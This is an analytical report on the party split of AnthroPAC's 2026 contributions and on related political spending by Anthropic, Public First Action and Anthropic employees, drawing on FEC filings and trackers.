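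No ordinary PAC moves that far. If one raised its Republican share from 20 to 50 percent, the gap would change by about 2.3 points. Even if that change came entirely from Democrats dropping out, the loss would be roughly 15 percent of the average rate. Another method, based on changes of party in the districts that mattered most to each company, gives an effect about twice as large. Li's own checks cast some doubt on that estimate, because donors seem to have been changing their behaviour before the PACs did.

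In the experiment, Li showed corporate PAC donors a fundraising letter listing fictitious candidates, and varied the candidates' parties at random. The amount donors said they would give fell by almost 30 percent as more of the candidates came from the opposing party. This was a survey, so no money changed hands. Micaela Isler, who ran the trade association for business PACs, also objected that the letter did not resemble the ones her members send. Still, about three in four donors could say which party received most of their PAC's money.

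Li's appendix sets out the company's problem as a simple product:

Total benefit = benefit from each dollar given × dollars raised

Both parts depend on how the PAC divides its money. For example, a committee with mostly Democratic donors might raise $400,000 and give 20 percent to Republicans, who control Congress. Moving to 50 percent would make each dollar 25 percent more useful to the company. If donations then fell by 15 percent, the remaining $340,000 would be worth as much as $425,000 under the old split, so the company would gain from the change. If they fell by 30 percent, the remaining $280,000 would be worth $350,000, and the company would do better to keep the old split or make a smaller change. (The numbers are invented, apart from the rough size of the two losses.) The best split normally lies between the one that would buy the most access and the one donors would like most.

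Most companies in Li's data faced little conflict, because the average PAC gave about 61 percent of its money to Republicans and its donors leaned Republican to a similar degree. Li described how Google, by contrast, angered many of its employees when it gave a larger share to Republicans after they took both chambers of Congress. She thought technology workers were well placed to object because they were relatively well informed and could find other jobs. She also found that donors in general had become more sensitive to party over the three decades.

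After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, companies came under pressure to stop funding the many Republicans in Congress who had voted against accepting the presidential election result. IGCC's *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?*, by Li and Richard DiSalvo, reports that in a CNN survey 87 companies promised to pause all federal giving and 36 promised to withhold PAC money specifically from those members. Li and DiSalvo found that employees, customers and shareholders could influence a company's PAC. But most PACs resumed giving during the same election cycle. According to United for Respect, a quarter of the contributions from Amazon's PAC in 2023–24 went to politicians the group considered election deniers.

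Employees can change a PAC's behaviour when they are angry enough, at least for a time, but they have rarely made a large company's PAC partisan.

### The forecast for AnthroPAC in April 2026

In April 2026, an ordinary company's PAC was likely to give somewhat more than half of its money to Republicans. Corporate PACs gave them an average of 56 percent in 2024, when they controlled only the House. Republicans now controlled both chambers, as they had in 2005–06, when corporate PACs gave them 65 percent.

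Anthropic was a plausible exception. Its employees leaned Democratic, were probably angry at the administration, and were exceptionally hard to replace, so management had reason to listen to them. AnthroPAC was also new and had no reserves, so it would have nothing to give if donors stayed away. Google's PAC, by contrast, ended 2024 with $2.2 million, enough to continue for years at its recent rate of spending even if every donor quit.

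Bonica's work suggests that a company's leaders could also make its PAC partisan. He argues that politically mixed boards keep companies out of party politics because directors cannot agree on a side, and that a company with like-minded leaders might start spending aggressively against a party it saw as hostile. His example was the oil, gas and coal industry's relations with Democrats. Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration looked similar, with the parties reversed. But its board was politically mixed, with both Chris Liddell and Reed Hastings as members, and the company was trying to repair those relations. Bonica also had little direct evidence for his argument, since hardly any large public company had behaved that way.

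The timing of the announcement made a donor revolt less likely. Anthropic's employees could read that AnthroPAC planned to fund both parties before it asked them for much money, if any. Those who could not accept this had no reason to join, so anyone who contributed had in effect agreed to support some Republicans. Employees' objections might therefore reduce the amount AnthroPAC raised without much changing how it divided the money between the parties.

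On this evidence, a reasonable forecast would have been that Republicans would receive between 40 and 55 percent of AnthroPAC's contributions. That range is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the conflict with the White House made a lower figure quite possible. But the doubters' prediction of about 20 percent would have come true only if employees' politics had affected AnthroPAC much more than they had affected Google's PAC.

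AnthroPAC could also have departed from the usual pattern by backing newcomers, whatever their party. Access-seeking committees mostly ignore newcomers, but a committee that chose candidates for their views on AI would sometimes fund them. Alex Bores, whose name the sceptics joked about in April, held no seat in Congress. Candidates without one received only about one in every sixteen dollars that corporate PACs gave in the 2024 cycle.

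## Where AnthroPAC's money went in 2026

AnthroPAC gave slightly more to Republican candidates than to Democratic ones. Transformer lists $104,000 for 43 Republicans and $94,250 for 38 Democrats, or 52 and 48 percent of the $198,250 total. This split is well within the range that seemed likely in April, judging by other companies' committees, and far from what the sceptics expected.

These figures are not final. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the site collects new FEC filings every six hours, so it can't be more current than a committee's latest report. Transformer dated its list of candidates 1 December, but its totals for AnthroPAC's receipts and spending stop at 14 October. By then the committee had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669, which left $82,268. The gifts Transformer lists to candidates and other committees total $321,750, only $81 more than that spending. (The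 difference probably means at least one entry is late or wrong.) Because the two totals are so close, the list seems to leave out the last three weeks of the campaign, which committees had until 3 December to report.

AnthroPAC's remaining $82,268 could change the split. The Republican share would fall to 37 percent if all of it went to Democratic candidates and rise to 66 percent if all of it went to Republicans. Even 37 percent is about twice the share that would have been expected from employees' past donations.

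### Who paid for it

According to Transformer's list of donations by Anthropic staff, 51 people gave AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum. Their combined $255,000 made up 63 percent of what it had raised. They include two co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. A third, Jared Kaplan, gave $2,080. Dario Amodei is not among the listed donors of $1,000 or more.

Another 24 people, including Kaplan, had each made five payments of $416. Twelve payments would total $4,992, just under the annual cap, so these are probably monthly payroll deductions. If so, AnthroPAC has a modest regular income to spend after the 2026 election.

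At least 24 of the 51 maximum donors also gave their own money to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener or Manny Rutinel, all Democrats running for the House. Many Democratic donors were therefore willing to fund a committee that gave half its money to Republicans, despite the worry that Democratic employees would refuse to pay for Republican campaigns. Some employees may well have refused, but the filings would not show it.

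### The largest gift

James Risch of Idaho, the Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received the most, at $7,500 in two entries. No other candidate received more than $3,500.

The tracker's figure of $7,500 for Risch is odd because AnthroPAC could give a candidate only $7,000 across the primary and general elections until it qualified for the higher limit, on 3 October at the earliest. It could legally have given $7,500 by, for example, giving $2,500 before Idaho's primary on 19 May and $5,000 in October for the general election. The tracker may also have counted part of a gift twice, or AnthroPAC may have given too much, in which case Risch's campaign would have to return the excess.

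Risch's entry accounts for most of the Republican lead. Without it, Republicans received $96,500 and Democrats $94,250, a nearly even split that AnthroPAC may have intended.

The gifts were also similar in size. The average was $2,419 for a Republican and $2,480 for a Democrat, and the median was $2,500 for both. Fifteen Democrats and eleven Republicans received at least $3,500.

### Gifts to other committees

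AnthroPAC gave another $123,500 to party committees, groups within the parties, leadership PACs and similar funds. The four House and Senate campaign committees, two per party, received $15,000 each, which is the yearly limit for an established PAC. AnthroPAC's own limit was still almost three times as high, so it evidently chose to give equal amounts of the customary size.

AnthroPAC split its money less evenly among groups within the parties. It gave $5,000 each to five Democratic groups: the political committees of the Congressional Black Caucus, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus and the centrist New Democrat Coalition; Aspire PAC, which supports Asian American and Pacific Islander candidates; and Elect Democratic Women. The House Conservatives Fund was the only Republican group to receive such a gift.

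The remaining $33,500 went to funds that mostly belong to individual politicians, and it is harder to sort by party. The name Fongress PAC resembles that of Vince Fong, a California Republican, and the Laurel Lee Victory Fund shares a name with a Florida Republican. Wild and Wonderful PAC takes its name from the slogan of West Virginia, which sends only Republicans to Congress. These three funds received $14,000. Alabama First PAC's name suggests a Republican less conclusively, because Alabama also has Democrats in the House. The names of the other six funds, such as Spike PAC and In the Arena PAC, don't indicate a party.

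| Recipients | Republican | Democratic | Party unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $104,000 | $94,250 | – |
| Party campaign committees | $30,000 | $30,000 | – |
| Groups within a party | $5,000 | $25,000 | – |
| Leadership PACs and similar funds | $14,000 | – | $19,500 |
| Total | $153,000 | $149,250 | $19,500 |

Republicans therefore received between 48 and 54 percent of everything AnthroPAC gave, depending on who owns the unidentified funds. The table's entry for Fongress PAC is doubtful. It shows two gifts of $3,500, on 25 August and 18 September, and the $7,000 total is above the $5,000 that a PAC may give a leadership PAC in a year. AnthroPAC may have reissued a cheque, or part of the money may have been meant for Fong's campaign. Removing one gift would lower the Republican share by about half a percentage point.

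### When the money went out

Transformer lists AnthroPAC's 21 gifts to other committees with their dates. The dates show no pattern of giving to Democrats first and adding Republicans once reporters started counting, as a committee worried about its reputation might have done.

The first contributions are dated 29 June, when AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to the House Republicans' campaign committee and $20,000 to four of the Democratic groups. The Republican donation came at one of the worst moments in Anthropic's relations with the Republican administration, because the Commerce Department's export controls were still keeping Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market.

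Both Senate campaign committees received their money on 6 August. House Democrats' campaign committee received its money on 25 September, almost three months after its Republican counterpart. By the end of August, Republican committees had received at least $40,500 and Democratic ones $35,000, not counting the unidentified funds. In September, the Democratic total passed the Republican one.

Only one of the 21 gifts, $1,500 to In the Arena PAC, came after Amodei signed the White House accord on 29 September, so the other 20 cannot have been a response to the friendlier relations that followed. The dates are weak evidence about strategy, however, because many fall in the last days of June and September, when campaigns press donors hardest before their quarterly accounts close.

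Transformer gives no dates for the gifts to candidates. The listed gifts match AnthroPAC's spending up to 14 October, so AnthroPAC must have made nearly all of them by then. But some of the Republicans may have received theirs in the first two weeks of October, after Trump said he liked Amodei.

Even the June gifts came almost three months after Sacks and others mocked the promise to fund both parties, so AnthroPAC never had a chance to show what it would have done if no one had been watching.

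### Members with power over Anthropic's business

AnthroPAC gave only to sitting members of Congress, with the possible exception of a recipient listed as Mike Rogers. This is probably the Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, but it could be the former congressman of the same name who was running for the Senate in Michigan.

The Washington Examiner reported at the launch that the money would go to candidates whose positions fit Anthropic's interests in AI policy. On views alone, Bores would have been an obvious choice, as the sceptics joked in April. But AnthroPAC gave nothing to him, to Rutinel or to Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, although Anthropic's staff donated generously to all three with their own money.

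Of the 29 senators who received money, 18 were not running in 2026 because their terms lasted until 2029 or 2031. They got $55,000, more than a quarter of what AnthroPAC gave to candidates. A donor who wanted to change the make-up of the Senate would have spent that money on close races. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, the only Democratic senator seeking re-election in a state Trump had won in 2024, received nothing. Georgia's other senator, Raphael Warnock, who was not on the ballot, received $2,500. AnthroPAC did give $2,500 to Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican whose seat the Democrats were trying hard to win.

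In the House, AnthroPAC supported vulnerable members of both parties. Zach Nunn of Iowa and Tom Barrett of Michigan, both Republicans in competitive districts, received $2,500 each. Democrats in difficult seats, including Marcy Kaptur of Ohio and Don Davis of North Carolina, received between $1,250 and $1,500. These donations largely cancel out in their effect on which party controls the House, but they may earn some gratitude from the members who win reelection.

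Committee posts explain much of the list. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, with a focus on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. That is about ten times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates, and many of the recipients sit on the committees that handle those subjects. This is what AnthroPAC gave to the campaigns of the senior Republican and Democrat on ten committees with power over AI, defence, intelligence, trade or spending:

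| Committee | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, $3,500 | Frank Pallone, $2,500 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, $2,500 | Gregory Meeks, $2,500 |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers, $2,500 (probably) | Adam Smith, $2,000 |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, $1,000 | Jim Himes, $2,000 |
| House Science | Brian Babin, none | Zoe Lofgren, $2,000 |
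| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton, $2,500 | Mark Warner, $2,500 |
| Senate Foreign Relations | James Risch, $7,500 | Jeanne Shaheen, none |
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz, none | Maria Cantwell, $3,500 |
| Senate Armed Services | Roger Wicker, none | Jack Reed, $3,500 |
| Senate Appropriations | Susan Collins, none | Patty Murray, $3,500 |

Nine of the ten senior Democrats received money, but only six of the ten Republican chairs did. Shaheen, the one Democrat who received nothing, was retiring. Most of the four Republicans who received nothing are senators, including Cruz, who has more influence over AI legislation than almost anyone else in the Senate.

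There is a similar gap among party leaders. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, received $3,500, and so did three members of the House Democratic leadership: Katherine Clark, Pete Aguilar and Ted Lieu. AnthroPAC gave the same amount to Tom Emmer, the House Republicans' whip, and to his deputy, Guy Reschenthaler. It gave nothing to the campaigns of the Senate majority leader, John Thune, or the House speaker, Mike Johnson. (Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, is missing too.)

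AnthroPAC gave nearly equal totals to the two parties, but it favored Republicans in the House and Democrats in the Senate. House Republicans received $66,500 and House Democrats $44,750. The Republican share, 60 percent, is close to the share that corporate PACs gave Republicans in House races in 2024. Senate Democrats received $49,500 and Senate Republicans $37,500, although Republicans held the majority.

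One explanation is that Anthropic felt closer to Senate Democrats, several of whom had taken its side against the Pentagon, including Adam Schiff, who received $3,500. Or some Republican senators may not have wanted the money. The list would not show offers that campaigns turned down.

### Their views on AI

The recipients disagree about how far to regulate AI. Some already supported parts of Anthropic's programme. Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons, for example, wanted to restrict chip sales to China. But the House Republicans on AnthroPAC's list voted for the 2025 House budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Anthropic was lobbying against. A vote on such a large bill is weak evidence of a member's views on AI, but Guthrie had a more direct role, because he chairs the committee that wrote the ban. AnthroPAC still gave him $3,500, which the sceptics would have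 had trouble predicting.

Three Republicans and three Democrats wrote the draft Great American AI Act. AnthroPAC gave $7,000 in total to the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and nothing to the Democrats, including Lori Trahan. It also gave nothing to Thune, Cruz or Amy Klobuchar, whose catastrophic-risk bill Anthropic had helped delay. This is a strange result for a committee that was supposed to favour Democrats, though six people are too few to prove a preference for Republicans.

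The company's stated criteria also include support for democratic governance. Senators Rick Scott, Jim Banks and Ted Budd, who each received $2,500, all voted in January 2021 against accepting some of the presidential election results (Banks and Budd were then in the House). Anthropic mentioned its criteria in an advertisement in October, after AnthroPAC had made most of its gifts, so the committee may not have been using them yet. If it was, it either applied this criterion loosely or meant something else by "democratic governance".

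### The accusation and the token-share prediction

Taken literally, the April accusation that AnthroPAC would fund only Democrats had proved false by 29 June at the latest, when the House Republicans' committee received $15,000 from the PAC.

The more careful prediction, that Republicans would receive a token share, is hard to reconcile with AnthroPAC's donations. If AnthroPAC had followed the 82 percent Democratic share of its employees' past donations, Republican candidates would have received at most about $36,000. They received nearly three times that, in gifts about the same size as the Democrats'. The Republican House committee also received its money first.

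A sceptic could still point out that an ordinary corporate PAC would probably have given Republicans more, since such committees gave them 56 percent even in 2024. By that standard, AnthroPAC's 52 percent for Republicans leans towards the Democrats by a few percentage points. The missing Republican chairs, the Senate figures and the extra $20,000 for Democratic groups all fit that reading. The lean may reflect the influence of a mostly Democratic workforce, or preparation for a Congress in which Democrats had more power.

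The filings are poor evidence of motive. A company that sincerely wanted allies in both parties would have made much the same donations as one that wanted access to powerful people, or one that wanted to embarrass Sacks. The gifts to senators who were not running make access the most likely motive, because money for a distant campaign does more to maintain a relationship than to win an election. Anthropic could have had all three motives.

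AnthroPAC's record also covers only one election cycle. It chose its recipients while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and a committee seeking access would shift towards Democrats if they gained power. In an advertisement for a political lead, quoted by Forlini, Anthropic says it wants "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties" to understand AI. This commits Anthropic to explaining the technology to both parties, but the committee could still divide its money differently in 2028.

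### How critics responded to the gifts

On 18 November, after the filings, Moynihan repeated the 99.8 percent figure about past donations and predicted that the company's stock market listing would enrich the Democrats. AnthroPAC's record does not disprove that figure, which covers earlier personal donations, but it does show that the figure was a bad guide to what the committee would do.

By then, other critics had moved to nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was buying influence across the Senate. In *Does Anthropic ‘Own the Senate’?*, a column for the conservative site RedState, Becker (2026) linked AI "dark money" to national security policy. AnthroPAC is not dark money, because it has to report its gifts and its larger donors. The term fits a 501(c)(4) such as Public First Action much better.

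The dispute was about Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic wants to keep out of China. In *Funny how all 46 lawmakers*, a post on Investment Watch Blog, Mark (2026) passed on an online list of 26 senators and 20 House members who had reportedly received money connected to Anthropic. Five days later, in *19 senators took Anthropic money*, Mark (2026) complained that the 19 had then "grilled" Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about China. AnthroPAC itself gave to 29 senators and 52 House members, so the list of 46 was not simply copied from its filings. As with the 99 percent figure, "Anthropic-linked" can mean almost anything.

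Coons and Ricketts introduced their bill to restrict chip sales in December 2025, four months before AnthroPAC existed, and Cotton had taken the same view even earlier. It is therefore more likely that AnthroPAC gave to some senators because they already agreed with Anthropic about chips than that its money bought their positions. Critics could still fairly object that the company was rewarding its allies, though on this issue those allies came from both parties.

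## Other political money from Anthropic and its staff

AnthroPAC split its money almost evenly between the parties, but it might have done the same if it were a front for larger, partisan sums given through other channels. For every dollar AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October, Anthropic gave $99 to Public First Action, and its employees gave about $12 to other AI-related groups and candidates.

| Money | Amount | What it could pay for |
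|---|---|---|
| AnthroPAC's receipts to 14 October | $403,937 | Gifts to candidates, parties and other committees |
| Employees' gifts to AI-related groups and candidates | $5.29 million, including $360,074 to AnthroPAC | Election campaigning |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Public education and policy work, but not elections |

Transformer compiled the employees' total from FEC filings. Anthropic's own money is by far the largest sum, but the company says that money cannot be used for election campaigning. Employees' money could be, and most of it helped Democrats.

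### Anthropic's $40 million

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026, it complained of the "vast resources" behind opponents of AI safeguards. The announcement mentioned no limit on how the group could use the gift, and reporters generally assumed that the money would pay for campaigning in the midterms. Bloomberg Government, for example, titled its report *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

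Such a gift could have been illegal. Companies may normally give unlimited sums to super PACs, but federal law forbids government contractors to contribute to any committee for use in federal elections. Anthropic was such a contractor. (Its employees may still donate, and so may AnthroPAC, because the money is theirs and not the company's.)

In April Transformer asked Anthropic whether its gift complied with the ban. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither the company nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction before, though news stories had assumed the opposite for two months.

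The restriction is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to stay out of the midterms, since a contractor had no lawful alternative. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that another contractor, the AI search company Perplexity, gave $100,000 to a super PAC through a technically separate entity. Anthropic did go somewhat further than the law required. When it gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local elections, although the federal ban does not cover state and local ones.

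Anthropic's two months of silence were probably politically useful. Transformer argued that Public First Action had looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future, a much richer super PAC network that favours light regulation. Leading the Future's main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A member of Congress who believed that Anthropic would pay for campaign advertising might have been more willing to support AI safeguards, even though the company had not paid for any.

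Some critics still describe the gifts as election money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) lists Anthropic among AI companies and executives who gave a combined total of more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. It calls this an "open effort to elect candidates". That description fits Brockman's and Andreessen's money better than Anthropic's, unless the restriction makes no practical difference.

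### Whether the restriction makes a difference

The usual objection is that money is fungible, so a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

The objection is especially strong for a 501(c)(4), which in practice must usually spend less than half its money on elections. Each extra dollar it spends on education therefore lets it spend more on campaigning.

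Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* gives figures that allow a rough estimate. Anthropic had given $20 million of that total by then. Without that gift, Public First Action could have spent just under $30 million of the remaining $60 million on elections. With it, the limit rose to just under $40 million, all of which could come from other donors. Anthropic's second gift would have raised the limit to $50 million, even if nobody else gave more. The company's $40 million could therefore have allowed an extra $20 million of campaigning without breaking the restriction.

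Public First Action does not seem to have needed the extra room to spend that Anthropic's money gave it, at least in the first half of the year. It sent super PACs at least $5.5 million in the first quarter and nearly $10 million in the second, which is about half of what it could have spent without Anthropic. These figures exclude any campaigning it paid for directly. Anthropic's money still helped, because it could cover staff, polling and advertising that other donors would otherwise have had to pay for.

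The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Transformer describes a Public First Action ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", a Democrat, and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad did not tell viewers how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under the tax rules, but many would have taken it as an endorsement. The group had also bought early advertising for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, according to *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Political Group Backing AI Safety Rules*.

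Anthropic thus bears some responsibility for Public First Action's campaigning, even if none of Anthropic's money paid for it. Whether that campaigning was partisan depends on how the group and its super PACs divided their money between the parties.

### The three super PACs

Public First PAC, the bipartisan super PAC, can pass money to its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, or its Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC. In the first quarter, it split its transfers about five to two in favor of the Democratic arm. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC in July, shows four transfers between 22 May and 12 June, totaling $3.3 million, all to the Democratic arm. Over the first half of the year, Public First PAC gave $4.04 million to the Democratic arm, 93 percent of the total, and $300,000 to the Republican arm.

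Public First Action also sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic arm, a super PAC, in the second quarter, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). That brought the arm's known income from the network to about $14 million by the end of June.

The Republican arm's income is less clear. Axios reported that it had $1.3 million left at the end of March after spending heavily on House primaries in Texas, so it must have received much more than the $300,000 from Public First PAC. It was still far behind and had only about $315,000 by the end of June.

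Most of the Democratic money supported Alex Bores in the Manhattan primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The network's next-largest known commitment to a Democrat was about $1.6 million for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina.

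Three weeks after the New York primary, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans, about as much as its network had spent on Bores. Axios reported that more than $7 million of advertising was already under way. The ads supported Republicans including Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. The group planned to back a dozen Republicans who had voted or worked for tighter controls on chips, or had kept a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, describes the aim more broadly as increasing support for AI safeguards among conservatives.

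A sceptic may reasonably see the project as an attempt to restore the balance after a costly Democratic primary. It also isn't clear how much of the $15 million the group eventually spent, or how much went into elections. Hawley, for instance, was not on the ballot in 2026. Anthropic announced its second $20 million four days after the project, and its restricted money could probably pay for advertisements that praise sitting lawmakers without asking for votes.

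Nobody seems to have published a full count of the network's spending by party through November. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) comes nearest, reporting that AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. This is some of the best evidence for the critics. But the count includes any AI-sceptic groups unconnected to Anthropic, and it does not separate out attacks in Republican primaries, which help another Republican. It also seems to omit the Bores campaign, because the only candidates it names as having received more than $1 million in support from such groups are Foushee and Carlos De La Cruz Jr., a Republican in Texas.

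Leading the Future and its allies leaned the other way, toward Republicans, but less strongly. By Rouhandeh's count, pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

Democrats did well in the general election, and Stan notes that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs had spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) were more careful in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, where they thought it unclear how much AI had affected races for Congress, since more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

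Transformer criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs while campaigning for transparency at AI companies. Leading the Future, by contrast, disclosed the donors to its super PACs. The $5.5 million could not have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, but it could have come from the company's executives or employees. A founder could give Public First Action $10 million without appearing in any FEC filing, so any total for donations by Anthropic's staff is a minimum.

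### What employees gave

Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May 2026. Five of his employees added almost $2.2 million in June, most of it between 8 and 11 June. Public First PAC sent $2 million to its Democratic arm on 12 June, shortly before the New York primary. The six donors gave 93 percent of what Public First PAC raised that quarter.

A critic could point out that less than a month after Anthropic disclosed that its own money could not pay for campaigning, its chief executive began paying for some of it himself. Before these donations became public, Anthropic told Transformer that employees make political donations "as private citizens". There is no public evidence that the company asked anyone to give to Public First PAC. But four large gifts from Anthropic's staff in four days suggest that somebody organised an appeal, and Public First is the obvious candidate.

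These are the recipients in Transformer's tracker:

| Recipient | From Anthropic staff | Whom the money helped |
|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | $3.15 million | Democrats, judging by its transfers that quarter |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC | $790,000 | Alex Bores |
| Seven candidates for Congress | $780,162 | Democrats |
| AnthroPAC | $360,074 | Both parties, about equally |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $105,000 | Republicans |
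| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $100,000 | Democrats |

The seven candidates were Bores ($263,000), Scott Wiener ($202,199), Manny Rutinel ($191,863), Mallory McMorrow ($63,000), Abdul El-Sayed ($28,600), Foushee ($17,500) and Colin Allred ($14,000).

Excluding AnthroPAC, about 98 percent of employees' AI-related giving in 2026 helped Democrats. That is close to the share Breitbart reported in April for past donations.

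But the percentage depends heavily on six donors, including Amodei, who gave $4.1 million of the $5.29 million through super PACs. It also depends on how one treats Public First PAC, which supports both parties. Amodei gave to it before it had sent the Democratic arm anything that quarter. If Public First PAC is left out as well, the Democratic share is 94 percent.

A more serious problem is that the tracker covers only recipients connected to AI policy. It would not show an employee's donation to an ordinary Republican senator or to the Democratic National Committee.

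The gap is probably large. In the spring, Transformer counted more than $880,000 that Anthropic's employees had given directly to campaigns by the end of March, including about $296,000 to Bores and Wiener. The tracker lists only about $315,000 for the other five candidates, even with later donations included, so at least $270,000 must have gone to recipients it does not list. Nobody appears to have published those recipients' names or parties.

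Even if Republicans had received all of that $270,000, which is very unlikely, about 93 percent of the known total would still have helped Democrats. The missing recipients could change the Democratic share of direct gifts to candidates much more, from 100 percent on the tracker's list to 74 percent if all the missing money went to Republicans.

Direct gifts are small compared with super PAC spending, but a dollar given directly is worth more to a candidate. A campaign can spend it on staff or rallies, whereas a super PAC must choose its advertisements without consulting the campaign. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates therefore prefer to raise money for their own campaigns first.

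### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 in 2026 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Republicans to the Senate. The tracker omits the gift because the fund has no particular connection with AI. Adding it to the staff's other donations would lower the Democratic share from 98 to about 93 percent. That calculation is slightly biased toward Republicans, since it adds a Republican gift from outside the tracker without a search for Democratic ones.

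Brown had shown little interest in the party before. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier federal donations from him: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democratic candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 to a Democrat in Oregon in 2022. His wife, an investor and entrepreneur, began giving to Republicans in April 2026 and made more than half a dozen maximum donations that month. The couple had bought a house in Washington that year, and Brown had become Anthropic's go-between with the White House.

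Shultz suspects a conveniently timed rebranding, which seems likely. The couple began donating to Republicans while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and people who knew them told The Wall Street Journal that they wanted to build relationships in Washington. But the Journal also calls Brown a Republican, and he may have changed his mind about politics at a time that suited his company. The $250,000 is a modest sum for someone with an estimated fortune of $15.5 billion.

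FEC records leave out donations to candidates for state office, so Shultz also searched state databases. In September Brown gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, a month after she won the Republican nomination. Someone with his name, middle initial and employer also gave $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local offices in Texas. That donor is listed as an engineer rather than a co-founder, but Shultz found no other Thomas B. Brown at Anthropic.

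Other Anthropic executives and employees also gave money to Blackburn, in a single week in late June. Shultz takes this as a sign of a coordinated effort, a fundraiser or both. Blackburn was then in a difficult primary and needed the money more than she did in September. She had led the Senate's removal of the ban on state AI laws in 2025, so the donors had a policy reason to support her. They may also have wanted a friendly Republican senator, because the Commerce Department was keeping Anthropic's two best models off the market that week.

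These donations weaken the idea that AnthroPAC is a balanced committee that hides a Democratic operation. If Anthropic coordinated any of its staff's personal donations, the ones to Blackburn are among the most likely, and they helped a conservative Republican.

### Party or AI policy

The staff's preference for Democrats could reflect loyalty to the party or agreement with particular candidates about AI. Most donations fit both explanations, except those in races where employees backed one Democrat over another.

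The Manhattan race is the clearest case, because a Democrat was practically certain to win the seat and money for Bores could barely affect the party's chances of controlling the House. Employees gave $263,000 to his campaign and $790,000 to Dream NYC. Much of the $3.15 million they gave Public First PAC probably reached the same race through Jobs and Democracy PAC. As much as $4.2 million of the $4.8 million that helped Democrats may therefore have gone into a contest between Democrats.

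Lasher's support for AI safety complicates this a little, since employees who cared about the issue would have got a sympathetic congressman either way. But Bores had helped write a state law that AI companies were watching closely, and Leading the Future had made an example of him. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), donors said party affiliation was not their main motive. They feared that industry spending would frighten candidates into silence. Not all of these donors worked for Anthropic, and people tend to describe their own motives favorably, but the New York figures support their account.

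OpenAI employees made similar donations, although their company's president was funding the other side. The San Francisco news site Mission Local found that 16 of them had given Bores $86,000 by the end of June, while 45 Anthropic employees had given him $254,000. Seventeen OpenAI employees gave $93,000 to Wiener, who was running for another safe Democratic seat, in San Francisco. The similar giving at OpenAI makes it less likely that Anthropic was directing its staff's donations. The political scientist Zhao Li told Mission Local that employees at the two companies "might be on the same side" about AI safety.

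Other races fit the partisan explanation better. Rutinel was running in a competitive Colorado district held by a Republican, so his winning would also have gained the Democrats a seat. In Michigan, McMorrow and El-Sayed sought the same Democratic nomination for an open Senate seat, and a few employees gave the maximum to both. Those employees may have wanted to stop a third candidate, or just to keep the seat Democratic. The three candidates received about $283,000, or 36 percent of the direct gifts in the tracker.

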